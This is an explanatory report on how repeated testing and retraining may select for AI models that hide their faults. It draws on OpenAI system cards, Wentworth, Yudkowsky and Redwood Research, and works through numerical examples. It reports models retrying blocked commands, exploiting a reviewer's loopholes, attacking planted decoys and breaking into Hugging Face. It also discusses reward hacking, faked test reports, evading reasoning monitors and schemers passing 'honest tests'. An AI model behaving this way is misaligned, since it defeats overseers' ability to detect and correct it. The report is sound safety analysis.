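# How repeated testing and retraining selects for AI systems that look acceptable to their developers

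## How do developers test, reject and retrain AI systems?

Developers build AI systems in repeated rounds called development cycles. In each cycle, a company such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, trains a model, tests it, and then releases, patches or discards it. What its staff learn goes into the next model. Over many cycles, the process keeps some properties of models and loses others. Similarly, a grower who replants seed only from the sweetest melons ends up with sweet melons, along with any traits that happen to accompany sweetness, such as a thin skin. Selection pressure is the degree to which a process keeps models with one property and drops models without it, whether or not anyone intends this. Developers want systems that are useful and harmless, but they can act only on what their tests and testers detect, and a model can pass every test and still do harm.

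### From raw text to a finished model

Most of these systems are large language models, programs that produce text one fragment at a time. They can also run code, browse the web and send messages when connected to the right tools. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers use an algorithm to adjust the weights during training rather than setting them by hand.

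Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. OpenAI lists public internet text, material from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate as training data for its GPT-5.6 models. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, including a patient explanation or a racist rant, without particularly favouring the explanation. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions paired with good answers.

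Reinforcement learning can train a model without anyone supplying the right answer. The model attempts a task, a grader gives each attempt a score (the reward), and the algorithm makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. For a programming task, the grader can be a program that runs the code. When quality is a matter of judgement, developers collect ratings from people, who read two answers and mark the one they prefer. Collecting ratings is slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would choose, and use it to score the attempts. A reward model is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what developers want. The ratings it learns to predict are also a proxy, because a rater's preference after a minute's reading is only a rough guide to whether the answer was true or helpful.

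### What a safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation puts a model into a prepared situation and scores its behavior against fixed criteria. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's document describing the model's training and tests, includes one example. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain risky commands and can block them. Each test run starts just after a block. The model passes if it stops or finds a safer way to do the job, and fails if it retries much the same command or exploits a loophole in the reviewer's configuration. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed 5% of runs and Astra failed none.

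OpenAI built that test after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have trained on it. A good score on a test that a model has trained on may show only that the model has learned the test. A held-out test is one that the developer uses only to check the result, and keeps out of both training and the choice of training methods.

No developer can try a model in every situation it will meet. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) therefore calls the company's evaluations and observations proxies, and describes three sources of them: fixed tests for known problems, monitoring of models during training and real work, and auditor agents, which are AI systems that keep altering a task until the model misbehaves. A visible fault is one that a developer's current tests or testers would detect, and a hidden fault is one they would miss. A blind spot is a systematic gap in what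 a developer looks for or can recognise.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, further complicates testing. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how a grader will judge them and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although evaluation awareness would be expected to raise test scores. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use, so the test remained somewhat useful for comparing models even where it gave the wrong rate for how often they respected warnings in use.

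### One development cycle, selection by selection

The documents OpenAI published in 2026 let readers follow a model through a cycle of testing and retraining and see where selection occurs. Other companies may divide the work differently, and any company has reasons to describe its own safeguards favorably.

Selection happens first, and by far most often, when training updates a model's weights. Each step of reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score, including behaviour the designers did not foresee. Developers call it reward hacking when a model earns the score in a way they did not intend. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI added controls in August 2026 to discourage reward hacking, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards during this stage. Its staff also track the number of misbehaviour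 flags at each training step, and OpenAI uses these signals to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run, so people also select among whole training runs.

A long training run produces a series of saved versions of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots, and somebody has to choose one. The evidence about how they choose is indirect. In a company report in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to provoke bad behaviour, had access to snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training for several months before its release. This shows that testers judged several versions, but not by what rule one was chosen. Outsiders may learn more in future, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that independent assessors would receive checkpoints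 along with training and evaluation data.

Between runs, developers choose the training data and methods. OpenAI filters its data with classifiers that look for harmful content, and credits Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. It also runs small-scale tests first. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* records that in August 2026 the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to judge how models behaved.

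A test can shape a model without entering its training data, which makes this kind of selection easy to overlook. Researchers who see a score rise after a change of method tend to keep the method. The test of blocked commands was new for Astra. But OpenAI tracks its fixed tests across generations of models, and when its auditor agents expose a gap, it builds new fixed tests, which it uses to compare models and try out remedies. The people who design the training for Astra's successors already know the test and the scores on it, so it is no longer fully held out, even if no model ever trains on its items.

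Developers then decide whether to release the model. The fullest account of this decision is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November that divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI wrote it after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while attempting a security test in July. In the research stage, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), and has its strongest models look for ways out. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. According to IT之家's summary of the post, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, they can give it access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. External deployment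 opens the model to customers. OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring at the start, when it is least sure of the model, and more on the model's own conduct and on system-level controls as access widens.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The reviews can stop a model, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. They can also stop a model before it gets as far as public release, since Astra had to pass a set of alignment tests before employees could use it. At each stage, however, the reviewers judge whether the combined protections suffice for the model's capabilities and access. A model with a known fault may therefore go forward with the fault still in its weights if the safeguards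 around it look strong enough. To make the reasoning more rigorous, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it concedes that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power remains an aspiration.

The last selection happens after release, when users' reactions shape the next model. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 after finding that ChatGPT sometimes responded badly to people in distress. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts, changed the model, created new test sets, and had language models grade the answers. Comparing the version of 15 August with the one launched on 3 October, it reported 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. This process is routine for Astra, whose safety tests draw on real conversations in which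 existing models did poorly. Its test of factual accuracy uses conversations that users had flagged as containing errors, and Astra repeated those errors significantly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Users who believe a false answer have no reason to flag it, so this kind of test set mostly contains mistakes that people noticed.

### Changing a model and choosing between models

Training and rejection are both forms of selection. Training changes a model so that it scores better, and can produce behaviour that no earlier version had, while rejection only chooses among finished models. If five candidates all share a fault, rejecting four of them leaves the fault in the fifth. Rejection also cannot produce a trick for passing a test if none of the candidates has learned one, but training on that test might.

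Astra's card describes an attempt by OpenAI to keep a test separate from training. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company took very hard security exercises and planted decoys outside the assigned target, which an honest agent should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra in none. OpenAI had penalised cheating on other tasks during training but had not built training exercises around the decoys, so the result is some evidence that the training against cheating generalised. The company warns that a zero on two planted decoys is weak evidence about other situations. The separation is also hard to maintain over several cycles, because a developer who rejects a model usually changes the recipe and trains again, and the people designing the next model are influenced by the test result.

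This selection can happen without anyone intending it. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply, though no bacterium plans to resist. Similarly, staff who keep a model for its high score may also keep faults they do not want, and the model need not want to survive or know what a test is. If a model also hid its faults on purpose, that would be a second cause of faulty models being kept, in addition to selection.

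### Goodhart's law

The general hazard is known in economics as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The law is usually shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, the number of calls that a call-centre employee completes in an hour is a fair sign of competence as long as nobody's pay depends on it. Once the manager pays by that number, employees learn to hang up on difficult customers, and the count goes up while the service gets worse.

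Something similar happens with HealthBench, a public test of medical answers. It awards points for each criterion an answer meets, so a longer answer has more chances to score, whether or not the extra length helps a patient. GPT-5.5 has a raw score of 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, while Astra scores 56.9 with answers averaging 1,760. To adjust for length, OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers, which puts Astra ahead by 58.3 to 56.5. A developer choosing by raw score would have kept GPT-5.5. OpenAI could make the correction because its staff knew that length was inflating the scores.

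### Three ways for a harm to survive

An unmeasured harm is one the developer has no test for, whether or not a test is possible. Such a harm, or a fault the developer has tried to train away, can survive the development cycle in three ways. The labels for these three ways are specific to this report.

An unmeasured harm passes through when it survives because nothing selects for or against it. OpenAI measured how often agents obeyed improper instructions on a simulated message board. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 52% of samples and Astra in none. OpenAI's staff had also noticed agents communicating with other agents working for the same user in the same Codex set-up, but the company says none of its measurements captured this tendency. It is unclear whether this communication does any harm. If it does, a model that did it more often would score no worse on those measurements.

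Displacement means that retraining hides a visible fault instead of removing it. Suppose a model writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before an answer, that it will fake a result, and a grader lowers its score for this. Training may then suppress the faking, or only the sentence that announced it. OpenAI's guidelines address the second possibility. They advise against showing automated graders a model's reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade the monitors that read it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

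Training rewards some harmful behaviors because they make outputs look better to the people judging them. For example, raters without legal training might compare two answers to a tenant's question about an eviction notice. One answer correctly explains that the deadline depends on the type of tenancy. The other gives a firm date, which is wrong. If the raters prefer the firm date, training makes confident wrong dates more common, and ratings go up while more tenants miss their hearings.

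## Why might this process favour faults that developers cannot see?

The tenant's wrong date survives training because the raters cannot tell good legal advice from bad. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), thinks repeated testing and retraining generally tends to work this way. The argument has three premises: people who judge a model's work systematically overlook some faults, developers change the model only in response to what those people see, and some changes that satisfy them leave the faults in place. If these premises are true, each cycle removes visible faults and leaves hidden ones, so a growing share of the remaining faults are hidden.

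The first premise concerns systematic errors because random ones do much less damage. Suppose raters miss nine in ten invented quotations, and which ones they miss depends on how tired they are. Answers with invented quotations still score slightly worse on average, so training makes them rarer over many thousands of comparisons. But if no rater ever checks a quotation, inventing one doesn't lower an answer's score. It may even raise the score, since a perfect quotation looks better than a statement that none could be found.

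### The software executive

Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) describes how engineers normally work. They try a design, see what goes wrong, and change it until it works. Wentworth imagines a software executive who worries about errors. He pays programmers a bonus for changes that reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard, and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The programmers stop displaying messages when something breaks, so the dashboard looks better but customers have the same trouble as before. The design loop "fails at the 'see what goes wrong' step," as Wentworth puts it, and the product probably gets worse over time because nobody works on problems that nobody sees.

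Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method of training a model on people's ratings, works like the executive's bonus. He accepts that RLHF will probably fix some problems in the short term, but says it makes the remaining ones much harder to see, so a later catastrophe might come without warning. He calls RLHF the only alignment strategy he knows of that actively breaks the loop of finding and fixing problems. He expects the same result when any organisation notices a problem in its AI and trains until the problem stops showing, without dealing with the cause.

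The executive's scheme fails for two reasons that may not apply in every case. First, deleting an error message takes a minute while fixing a bug may take a week, so the bonus mostly leads to deletions. Second, the executive looks only at the dashboard, when complaints from customers would have shown him what was happening. AI developers have other sources of information, such as OpenAI's monitors, auditor agents and user complaints, so "breaks the loop" is too strong a description of RLHF as companies now use it. But these sources can miss the same faults that raters miss. For example, users won't complain about a false answer that convinces them.

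As with the resistant bacteria, this selection requires no intent, and Wentworth thinks it works even on weak systems. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) draws a similar analogy with animal camouflage, but leaves to future work how training would produce such concealment in particular models.

There is also a formal version, in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026). It describes a population of AIs that design their own successors. Each AI's fitness *f*, which determines how many successors it has, is the sum of a part that comes from real capability and a part that comes from deceiving evaluators:

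*f* = *f*<sub>C</sub> + *f*<sub>D</sub>

In the model, capability and deception evolve independently, so any reachable level of one can occur with any reachable level of the other. Their sum is highest when both are at their maximum, so selection pushes the population towards more of both. This result depends heavily on the assumption that deception helps an AI get selected without making it less capable. A developer who catches and discards deceptive AIs reduces or removes that advantage, at least for the kinds of deception the developer can catch. The model also describes AIs designing other AIs, so it shows at most that the argument is coherent. It is not evidence of how often a company's own tests reward deception.

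### More hidden faults, or only fewer visible ones?

The argument can support a weak conclusion, that most of the faults remaining after several cycles are hidden, or a strong one, that the model has more hidden faults than it had before. People who worry about the development cycle often argue for the weak conclusion and then speak as if they had shown the strong one.

Suppose a model has 1,000 faults. The developer's tests can detect 600 of them, and in each cycle the developer fixes 90% of the remaining detectable faults. After three cycles about 401 faults remain, and nearly all of them are hidden from the tests. The total has fallen by 60%, and hidden faults make up a larger share of it only because the developer fixed the detectable ones, not because any fault became harder to see.

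Now suppose that a fifth of the "fixed" faults were only displaced and remain in the model. Of the 540 faults that seem to disappear in the first cycle, 108 become hidden. By the end, the number of hidden faults has risen from 400 to about 520.

| Cycles completed | Visible faults | Hidden faults if every fix is real | Hidden faults if a fifth of fixes are displacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 400 |
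| 1 | 60 | 400 | 508 |
| 2 | 6 | 400 | 519 |
| 3 | fewer than 1 | 400 | 520 |

Even then the total number of faults has fallen by 48%, so retraining has left the model with fewer faults but made it harder to inspect. Whether it has become safer depends on how much harm each fault does. Retraining has in effect replaced 600 visible faults with 120 extra hidden ones. If a hidden fault does more than five times as much harm as a visible one, perhaps because nobody is watching for it, the model has become less safe. If only one in twenty faults were displaced, a hidden fault would have to do more than twenty times as much harm for this to be true.

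Retraining can also remove a hidden fault by accident when it has the same cause as a visible one. Astra's clean result on OpenAI's decoys may be an example, if it came from the penalties for cheating on other tasks. Suppose that for every 100 visible faults a developer seems to fix, *d* become hidden and *s* hidden faults disappear because they shared a cause with a visible one. The number of hidden faults rises only if *d* is greater than *s*. New tests can also reveal hidden faults, but the table doesn't include this effect.

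The weak conclusion therefore follows from little more than competent testing, and is not alarming by itself. The strong conclusion depends on whether satisfying the judges can leave the fault in place (the third premise) and how often this happens. The arguments below are reasons to expect displacement, but none of them gives a value for *d*.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

An older argument for displacement comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a well-known pessimist about AI. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the now-defunct explanatory website Arbital, describes an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice and subtract 100 points from any outcome in which the AI administers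 heroin, so it plans to use cocaine instead. When they ban all officially scheduled drugs, it starts to research a new one. When they ban drugging people by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do the job, then to pay humans to do it, and later to advertise heroin to willing customers.

Each ban fails because it misses options similar to the one it targets. Suppose the programmers dislike *X*, the option that the AI's scoring rule ranks highest, so they add a penalty *P* that applies to *X* and to whatever else they thought to include. The features that gave *X* a high score also give high scores to similar options, so the best option under the new rule is often one that closely resembles *X* but that *P* doesn't cover. The patched system may look fine until it becomes capable enough to find that option.

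Yudkowsky expects this when three conditions hold. First, the system must be searching for ways to reach a result, so that when one is blocked it may find another. Second, the setting must be too complicated for anyone to list all the alternatives. Nobody can list every chemical that works roughly like heroin, for example, whereas a programmer can check every square in noughts and crosses. Third, the programmers must be unable to state exactly what they want. Chess programmers don't face an endless series of patches, because the rules define checkmate and they can therefore state their goal exactly.

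In this story, though, the programmers can see each new plan, including the unblocked one involving cocaine. For the process to favour hidden faults, the penalty must miss the same faults that the developers miss, as can happen when a system is trained against a test. A grader that lowers the score whenever it detects a lie penalises only the lies it detects, so the nearest unblocked lie is one that it misses. Yudkowsky made this point in 2022 about tools that look for unwanted thoughts inside a model. He wrote that training against such a detector works partly in favour of better thoughts and partly in favour of bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He did not say how much of each to expect, so his claim leaves open whether such training would mostly remove bad thoughts or mostly hide them.

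Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, objected in the comments on Arbital that reasonable people would not build a system that maximises something and then rule out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because that design looks doomed anyway. Yudkowsky replied that systems trained on human approval, which Christiano favoured, would probably also end up searching for the highest score. Christiano was right about the design, since developers today do not write a formula for happiness. But they do penalise particular behaviours that they catch, as OpenAI did to discourage reward hacking and deception during training, and those penalties are open to Yudkowsky's objection.

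A system might also learn what its patches have in common. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one, then a red one. If the robot could learn from the list of bans, it might work out that it should not break vases at all. One commenter said that neural networks trained in the usual way tend to find simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another answered that the simple rule is sometimes the wrong one. For example, if a person gives the reward by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than everything the person wanted. The vase example is a thought experiment, and a comment that appears to be by the post's author says he no longer really agrees with it. The discussion mentions one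 real program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which devised strategies for a naval wargame and several times found a close variant of an old strategy after the rules changed.

Displacement therefore needs a hidden alternative that training can easily reach, because reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model actually tries. A model can hardly hide rudeness from a customer who reads every word, so penalising rudeness should mostly produce politeness. But if a coding model is penalised for falsely reporting that it ran the tests, it can easily write a more convincing false report, and learning to do so may take less change to the model than learning to run the tests. Displacement should be most common where faking the work is easier than doing it and the grader cannot tell the difference, as with the executive's programmers.

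### Different motives behind the same behaviour

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research apply similar reasoning to a model's motives. They define a motive as whatever in the model's processing drives its choices, including choices in situations that never came up in training. In their behavioral selection model, they expect the finished system to have motives that led it to act, during training, in ways that caused training to keep those motives.

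Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by Mallen, describes three families of motives that would do about equally well. Fitness-seekers aim for a high score, or to be kept and put to use. Schemers have some distant goal and score well because this keeps them around long enough to pursue it. Other systems have a mix of habits, such as flattering users and writing code that recognises the test cases, which together happen to earn high scores. Developers could not tell these systems apart by their scores, although they would behave quite differently once in use.

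Factors other than the score then determine which family appears, if any. Mallen suggests that simplicity may matter. A schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning, that scoring well is worthwhile only while it serves the distant goal, and this reasoning may weaken if it is never needed in training. He also thinks that well-meant motives could score nearly as well under some training methods, and says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

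So far this shows only that harmful motives could survive training. If training rewards the same behaviour from every family of motives, it does not favour the harmful ones or the well-hidden ones. Repeated testing and retraining can favour hidden motives, because developers remove the ones they can see. Mallen gives the example of an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training inside a sealed environment. A system that cares only about its present score should accept and set its reward to the maximum. A system that cares about being deployed should decline, because accepting would expose it. If the developers discard or retrain every model that accepts, they may end up with a model that has no bad motive or with one whose bad motive makes it decline, since both would pass the test.

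Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, says that without a race between developers, it would not be exceptionally difficult to avoid fitting a model too closely to the tests for bad motives. But if training keeps producing bad motives, a developer who protects the tests will keep finding them. The developer must then deploy a model with a known fault, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind competitors. Keeping the tests out of training is not enough either, because a change in method may teach the model a general habit of avoiding notice. Mallen therefore wants developers to find out why a change improved the results before they trust the improvement.

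The same selection can lower the quality of a model's ordinary work. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns of "Potemkin work", which is sound wherever someone can check it and shoddy elsewhere. Benchmarks give quick feedback on research that makes AI more capable, but safety research is often hard to check, so most of the shoddy work would be in safety research. The post describes its analysis as inherently speculative. It also warns that even when developers notice the misbehaviour, as they often do today, they may carry on because no single instance is bad enough to stop them.

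Mallen has since said that the model leaves out important influences on motives. He puts the most stress on reflection, meaning what a system concludes when it thinks about its own aims, and concedes that it may matter more than selection. He also expects AI systems to pick up motives from one another during use, through shared memory and messages, much as people get many of their motives from culture. The behavioral selection model gives a good reason to distrust a clean test record as evidence of good motives, but it provides no estimate of how common bad motives are.

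### Why trial and error works in most engineering

Aircraft have not become more dangerous with every generation, as one might expect if repeated testing strongly favoured hidden faults. Wentworth agrees that people are good at iterative design and that it works well in most fields. He adds that if it works for AI too, humanity probably survives anyway, so researchers should prepare for the possibility that it fails. This argument does not show how likely that failure is.

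In a comment on Max Harms's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Wentworth suggests that some fields improve because they have a safeguard, such as enough customers who can recognise a bad product and stop buying it. He thinks fields without one mostly make no progress or end up faking it. By this account, a single AI system could really improve at one job and only appear to improve at another, since users notice when code crashes but usually don't notice when legal advice is bad. Wentworth also worries about harms that never show up during testing, such as those of leaded petrol, which took decades to appear.

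A related objection is that real organisations create incentives like the executive's all the time, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that large organisations do hide problems at every level, often without anyone meaning to, and that outsiders tend to learn of them only after a disaster. He thinks humanity has survived this because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology. This is reasonable, but it addresses how bad the worst hidden faults could be rather than how often faults become hidden. A world in which organisations conceal many faults and mostly cope is compatible with a small *d*, or with a large *d* and modest harms. For today's AI systems, most of whose mistakes are not final, the record of ordinary organisations suggests damaging surprises more than ruin.

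### Could careful developers do better?

Harms, an alignment researcher and novelist, asks whether very careful people could start with an AI that is roughly corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it and shut it down, and improve it step by step until it is fully corrigible. He imagines a system called Yunna, about as capable as a thousand very clever people working together. Its makers can read its reasoning in ordinary language. Specialists study its internals, security experts set traps for it, and a wise and cautious man makes the final decisions. Politics and competitors do not interfere.

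Harms roughly estimates a 25% chance that a sudden jump in capability ends in disaster, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what corrigibility is and how to measure it. If these three groups of dangers are independent, the chance of escaping them all is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. He presents this as thinking aloud. He and Wentworth agree that the plan would probably fail, but disagree about whether anyone can know in advance that it must. His case is unusually favourable, so 11% is hardly a defence of what companies do now. The plan's target is also much harder than reducing the everyday harms of a chatbot.

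Harms hopes, in part, that a roughly corrigible AI would search its own mind for bad motives and report them. Wentworth replied that training can reward only text that sounds like the result of such a search, not the search itself, and that faking this text may be easier than doing the search. He noted that today's models, like people, sometimes settle on an answer and then make up a story about how they reached it.

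Harms answered with the example of a student learning algebra. A teacher who sees one right answer cannot be sure that the student understands, since the student may have cheated or learned a shortcut. But the teacher can ask harder questions, leave the room and set an essay on the principles, and each success is further evidence of understanding. Wentworth disagreed, saying that people who use something easy to measure as a guide to something hard to measure usually misunderstand how the two are related, and would do better to ignore the easy measure. This goes too far, since OpenAI's imperfect tests were still somewhat useful for comparing models. However, OpenAI could check those tests only against misbehaviour it could measure in real use, so the result supports Harms on visible faults but does not settle the dispute about hidden ones.

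Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) gives the most detailed defence of learning by trial and error. Yudkowsky had argued that the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. Christiano accepts that developers may have to get such a system right the first time, but argues that they can still learn from experiments beforehand. Researchers can build small models with deliberate faults and study how the faults respond to training, and they can study deception in systems too weak to do much damage. Solving deception would let them study other problems that it would otherwise hide.

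Christiano also thinks that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because developers shape training on purpose. He expects that if someone carefully bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, the descendants would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. He thinks the method would plausibly fail only at abilities far beyond today's. This is a reply to the third premise, since it suggests that the easiest way to seem friendly across many varied tests is often to be friendly. But Christiano accepts that many motives could lead a capable enough AI to behave in the ways that training rewards, so he does not treat good behaviour in training as proof of good motives.

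In a later comment on his own essay, Wentworth complained that many defenders of iteration have "some vague halo" around the idea and have not thought through how it fails. Christiano, however, describes one such failure himself. He writes that engineers usually fix their methods because a failed product forces them to, but that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. He therefore thinks that having to get a powerful system right the first time has only a modest effect on the scientific problem but makes the institutional problem vastly harder. Researchers can look for hidden faults before those faults cause a disaster, but a company whose product sells well is under little pressure to wait for the results.

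## How does repeated selection on an imperfect test work out in numbers?

Passing a safety test can be much stronger evidence that a model is safe if the developer discarded the models that failed than if it trained them until they passed. Alignment researchers have argued over a small example that shows how large the difference can be.

### Discarding failures or training them to pass

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, and an idea picked at random produces one only 10% of the time. The developer's test is fairly good, since 90% of aligned models pass it and 90% of misaligned models fail.

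Out of 1,000 models that the developer trains on random ideas from the list, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those also pass. A developer who discards each failure and tries again until a model passes therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one, five times the chance without a test. Since 180 models in 1,000 pass, this takes between five and six attempts on average.

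Now suppose the developer builds the test into training, so that a model loses reward whenever it fails. Suppose also that every misaligned model that fails has nearly the same weights as some misaligned model that passes. Training will probably find the small change that makes each failing model pass while leaving it misaligned. All 1,000 models then pass, but still only 100 are aligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned is back to 10%. Unlike the 50%, which follows from the arithmetic, this 10% depends on a guess about what training would do.

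Driving tests work in much the same way. If the examiner picks a route on the day, most people who pass can drive, but if she publishes it a month ahead, some people who can't drive well will practise that one route until they pass.

Real developers do some of both. Suppose they patch a share *t* of the failures so that they pass, without making any of them more or less aligned, and discard the rest. Aligned models then pass at a rate of 0.9 + 0.1*t*, and misaligned models at a rate of 0.1 + 0.9*t*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passing model is aligned is

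P(aligned given pass) = 0.1(0.9 + 0.1*t*) / [0.1(0.9 + 0.1*t*) + 0.9(0.1 + 0.9*t*)]

| Share of failures patched (*t*) | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Models trained per pass, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 3.8 |
| 0.25 | 24% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 |

The chance that a passing model is aligned falls fastest with the first few patches. Patching one failure in ten lowers it from 50% to 35%, because 810 of the 820 failures are misaligned and almost every patch adds another misaligned model to those that pass. Developers would be tempted to patch anyway because patching half the failures cuts the number of models they have to train by more than two-thirds (last column).

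The formula assumes that patching never makes a misaligned model aligned. If the developer patches every failure and a share *g* of the misaligned ones become aligned, the aligned share of all models is 0.1 + 0.81*g*. This reaches 50% when *g* is about 0.49. So if patching aligns roughly half of the misaligned models that fail, training on the test works as well as discarding failures, and takes one training run instead of five or six. The case against training on a test therefore depends on how often patches displace faults instead of fixing them.

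### Worse ideas and weaker tests

The 50% also depends on generous assumptions about the ideas and the test. If only 1% of ideas work, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, discarding failures raises the chance of an aligned model from 1% to about 2%. People who think aligned models are extremely rare, or good tests are extremely hard to build, can accept the argument for discarding failures and remain almost as pessimistic as before.

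More tests would help if they missed different misaligned models. In the original example, adding a second test of the same quality, with errors unrelated to those of the first, would raise the chance that a model that passes is aligned from 50% to 90%. But if the same team wrote both tests with the same blind spot, the misaligned models that pass the first will also pass the second, and the chance stays at 50%.

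The example also assumes that each training idea succeeds or fails independently. In practice, ideas tend to succeed or fail together, since they come from the same small community and often involve the same kind of model. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, so that each idea works 20% of the time, or very hard, so that none ever works. The average success rate is still 10%. In the easy case, a model that passes is aligned 69% of the time, and in the hard case it never is. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will get a pass in both cases, so the overall chance that the passing model is aligned is half of 69%, or about 35%.

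Models pass 26% of the time in the easy case and 10% in the hard one, so each failure makes it more likely that the developer is in the hard case. The first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned if no failures came before it, 34% after five failures, 19% after ten and about 3% after twenty. A company that has discarded twenty models may be very keen to release the one that finally passes, but on these assumptions it should hardly trust the result at all.

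### When a test is better used in training

Another researcher replied to the original example that it is not always better to keep a test out of training. The odds that a passing model is aligned are the product of two quantities:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(pass given aligned) / P(pass given misaligned)

In the example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test. An aligned model is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so the odds are even for a model that passes. Training on a test usually makes passing weaker evidence of alignment, because more misaligned models learn to pass, but it may also produce more aligned models to begin with. If training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and made the test useless, a model that passed would still have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% without the training.

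This could happen if a model's values form early and tend to last. A weak model may be unable to fake a test that a stronger one could fake easily, so early training on the test could make the model honest, and it could stay honest as it becomes more capable. The test would be useless by the end, but by then it would have helped make the model honest. This is speculation, as is the opposite assumption that training always produces a model that fakes the test.

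The reply also questions whether it matters that failing and passing models have similar weights. Suppose the developer adds a small penalty for failing, but the rest of training favours the failing version ten times as strongly as the penalty discourages it. The penalty may then change very little. The outcome depends on everything else that training rewards, so similar weights alone don't determine it.

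Some tests do harm even when a developer only uses them to discard models. For example, a developer might reject models that confess to many mistakes. This test would reject a mostly aligned model that admits its small faults and pass a dishonest model that admits nothing. Aligned models would then be less likely to pass than misaligned ones, and the developer would do better to take the first model without testing it.

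If a final training run costs billions of dollars, few companies will discard five of them. The reply suggests using cheap trial runs to identify bad training ideas and dropping those, instead of drawing again from the whole list. Developers already work more like this than like the original example.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Developers often compare several versions of a model and keep the one with the highest test score. The effect on a harm that the test does not measure depends on how closely that harm correlates with the score across the versions.

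Suppose both the score and the harm follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Measure each in standard deviations from the average candidate, where a standard deviation is the typical distance of a candidate from the average. Let *r* be the correlation between them, which runs from −1 to 1. Each candidate's harm is then

harm = *r* × score + a remainder unrelated to the score

When the developer picks the highest score, the remainder still averages zero, because the choice does not depend on the remainder. So the chosen candidate's expected harm is *r* times its expected score. The expected top score is 1.54 standard deviations above average with 10 candidates and 2.51 with 100.

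| Correlation of harm with score (*r*) | Winner's expected harm, best of 10 | Winner's expected harm, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.46 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | +0.46 | +0.75 |

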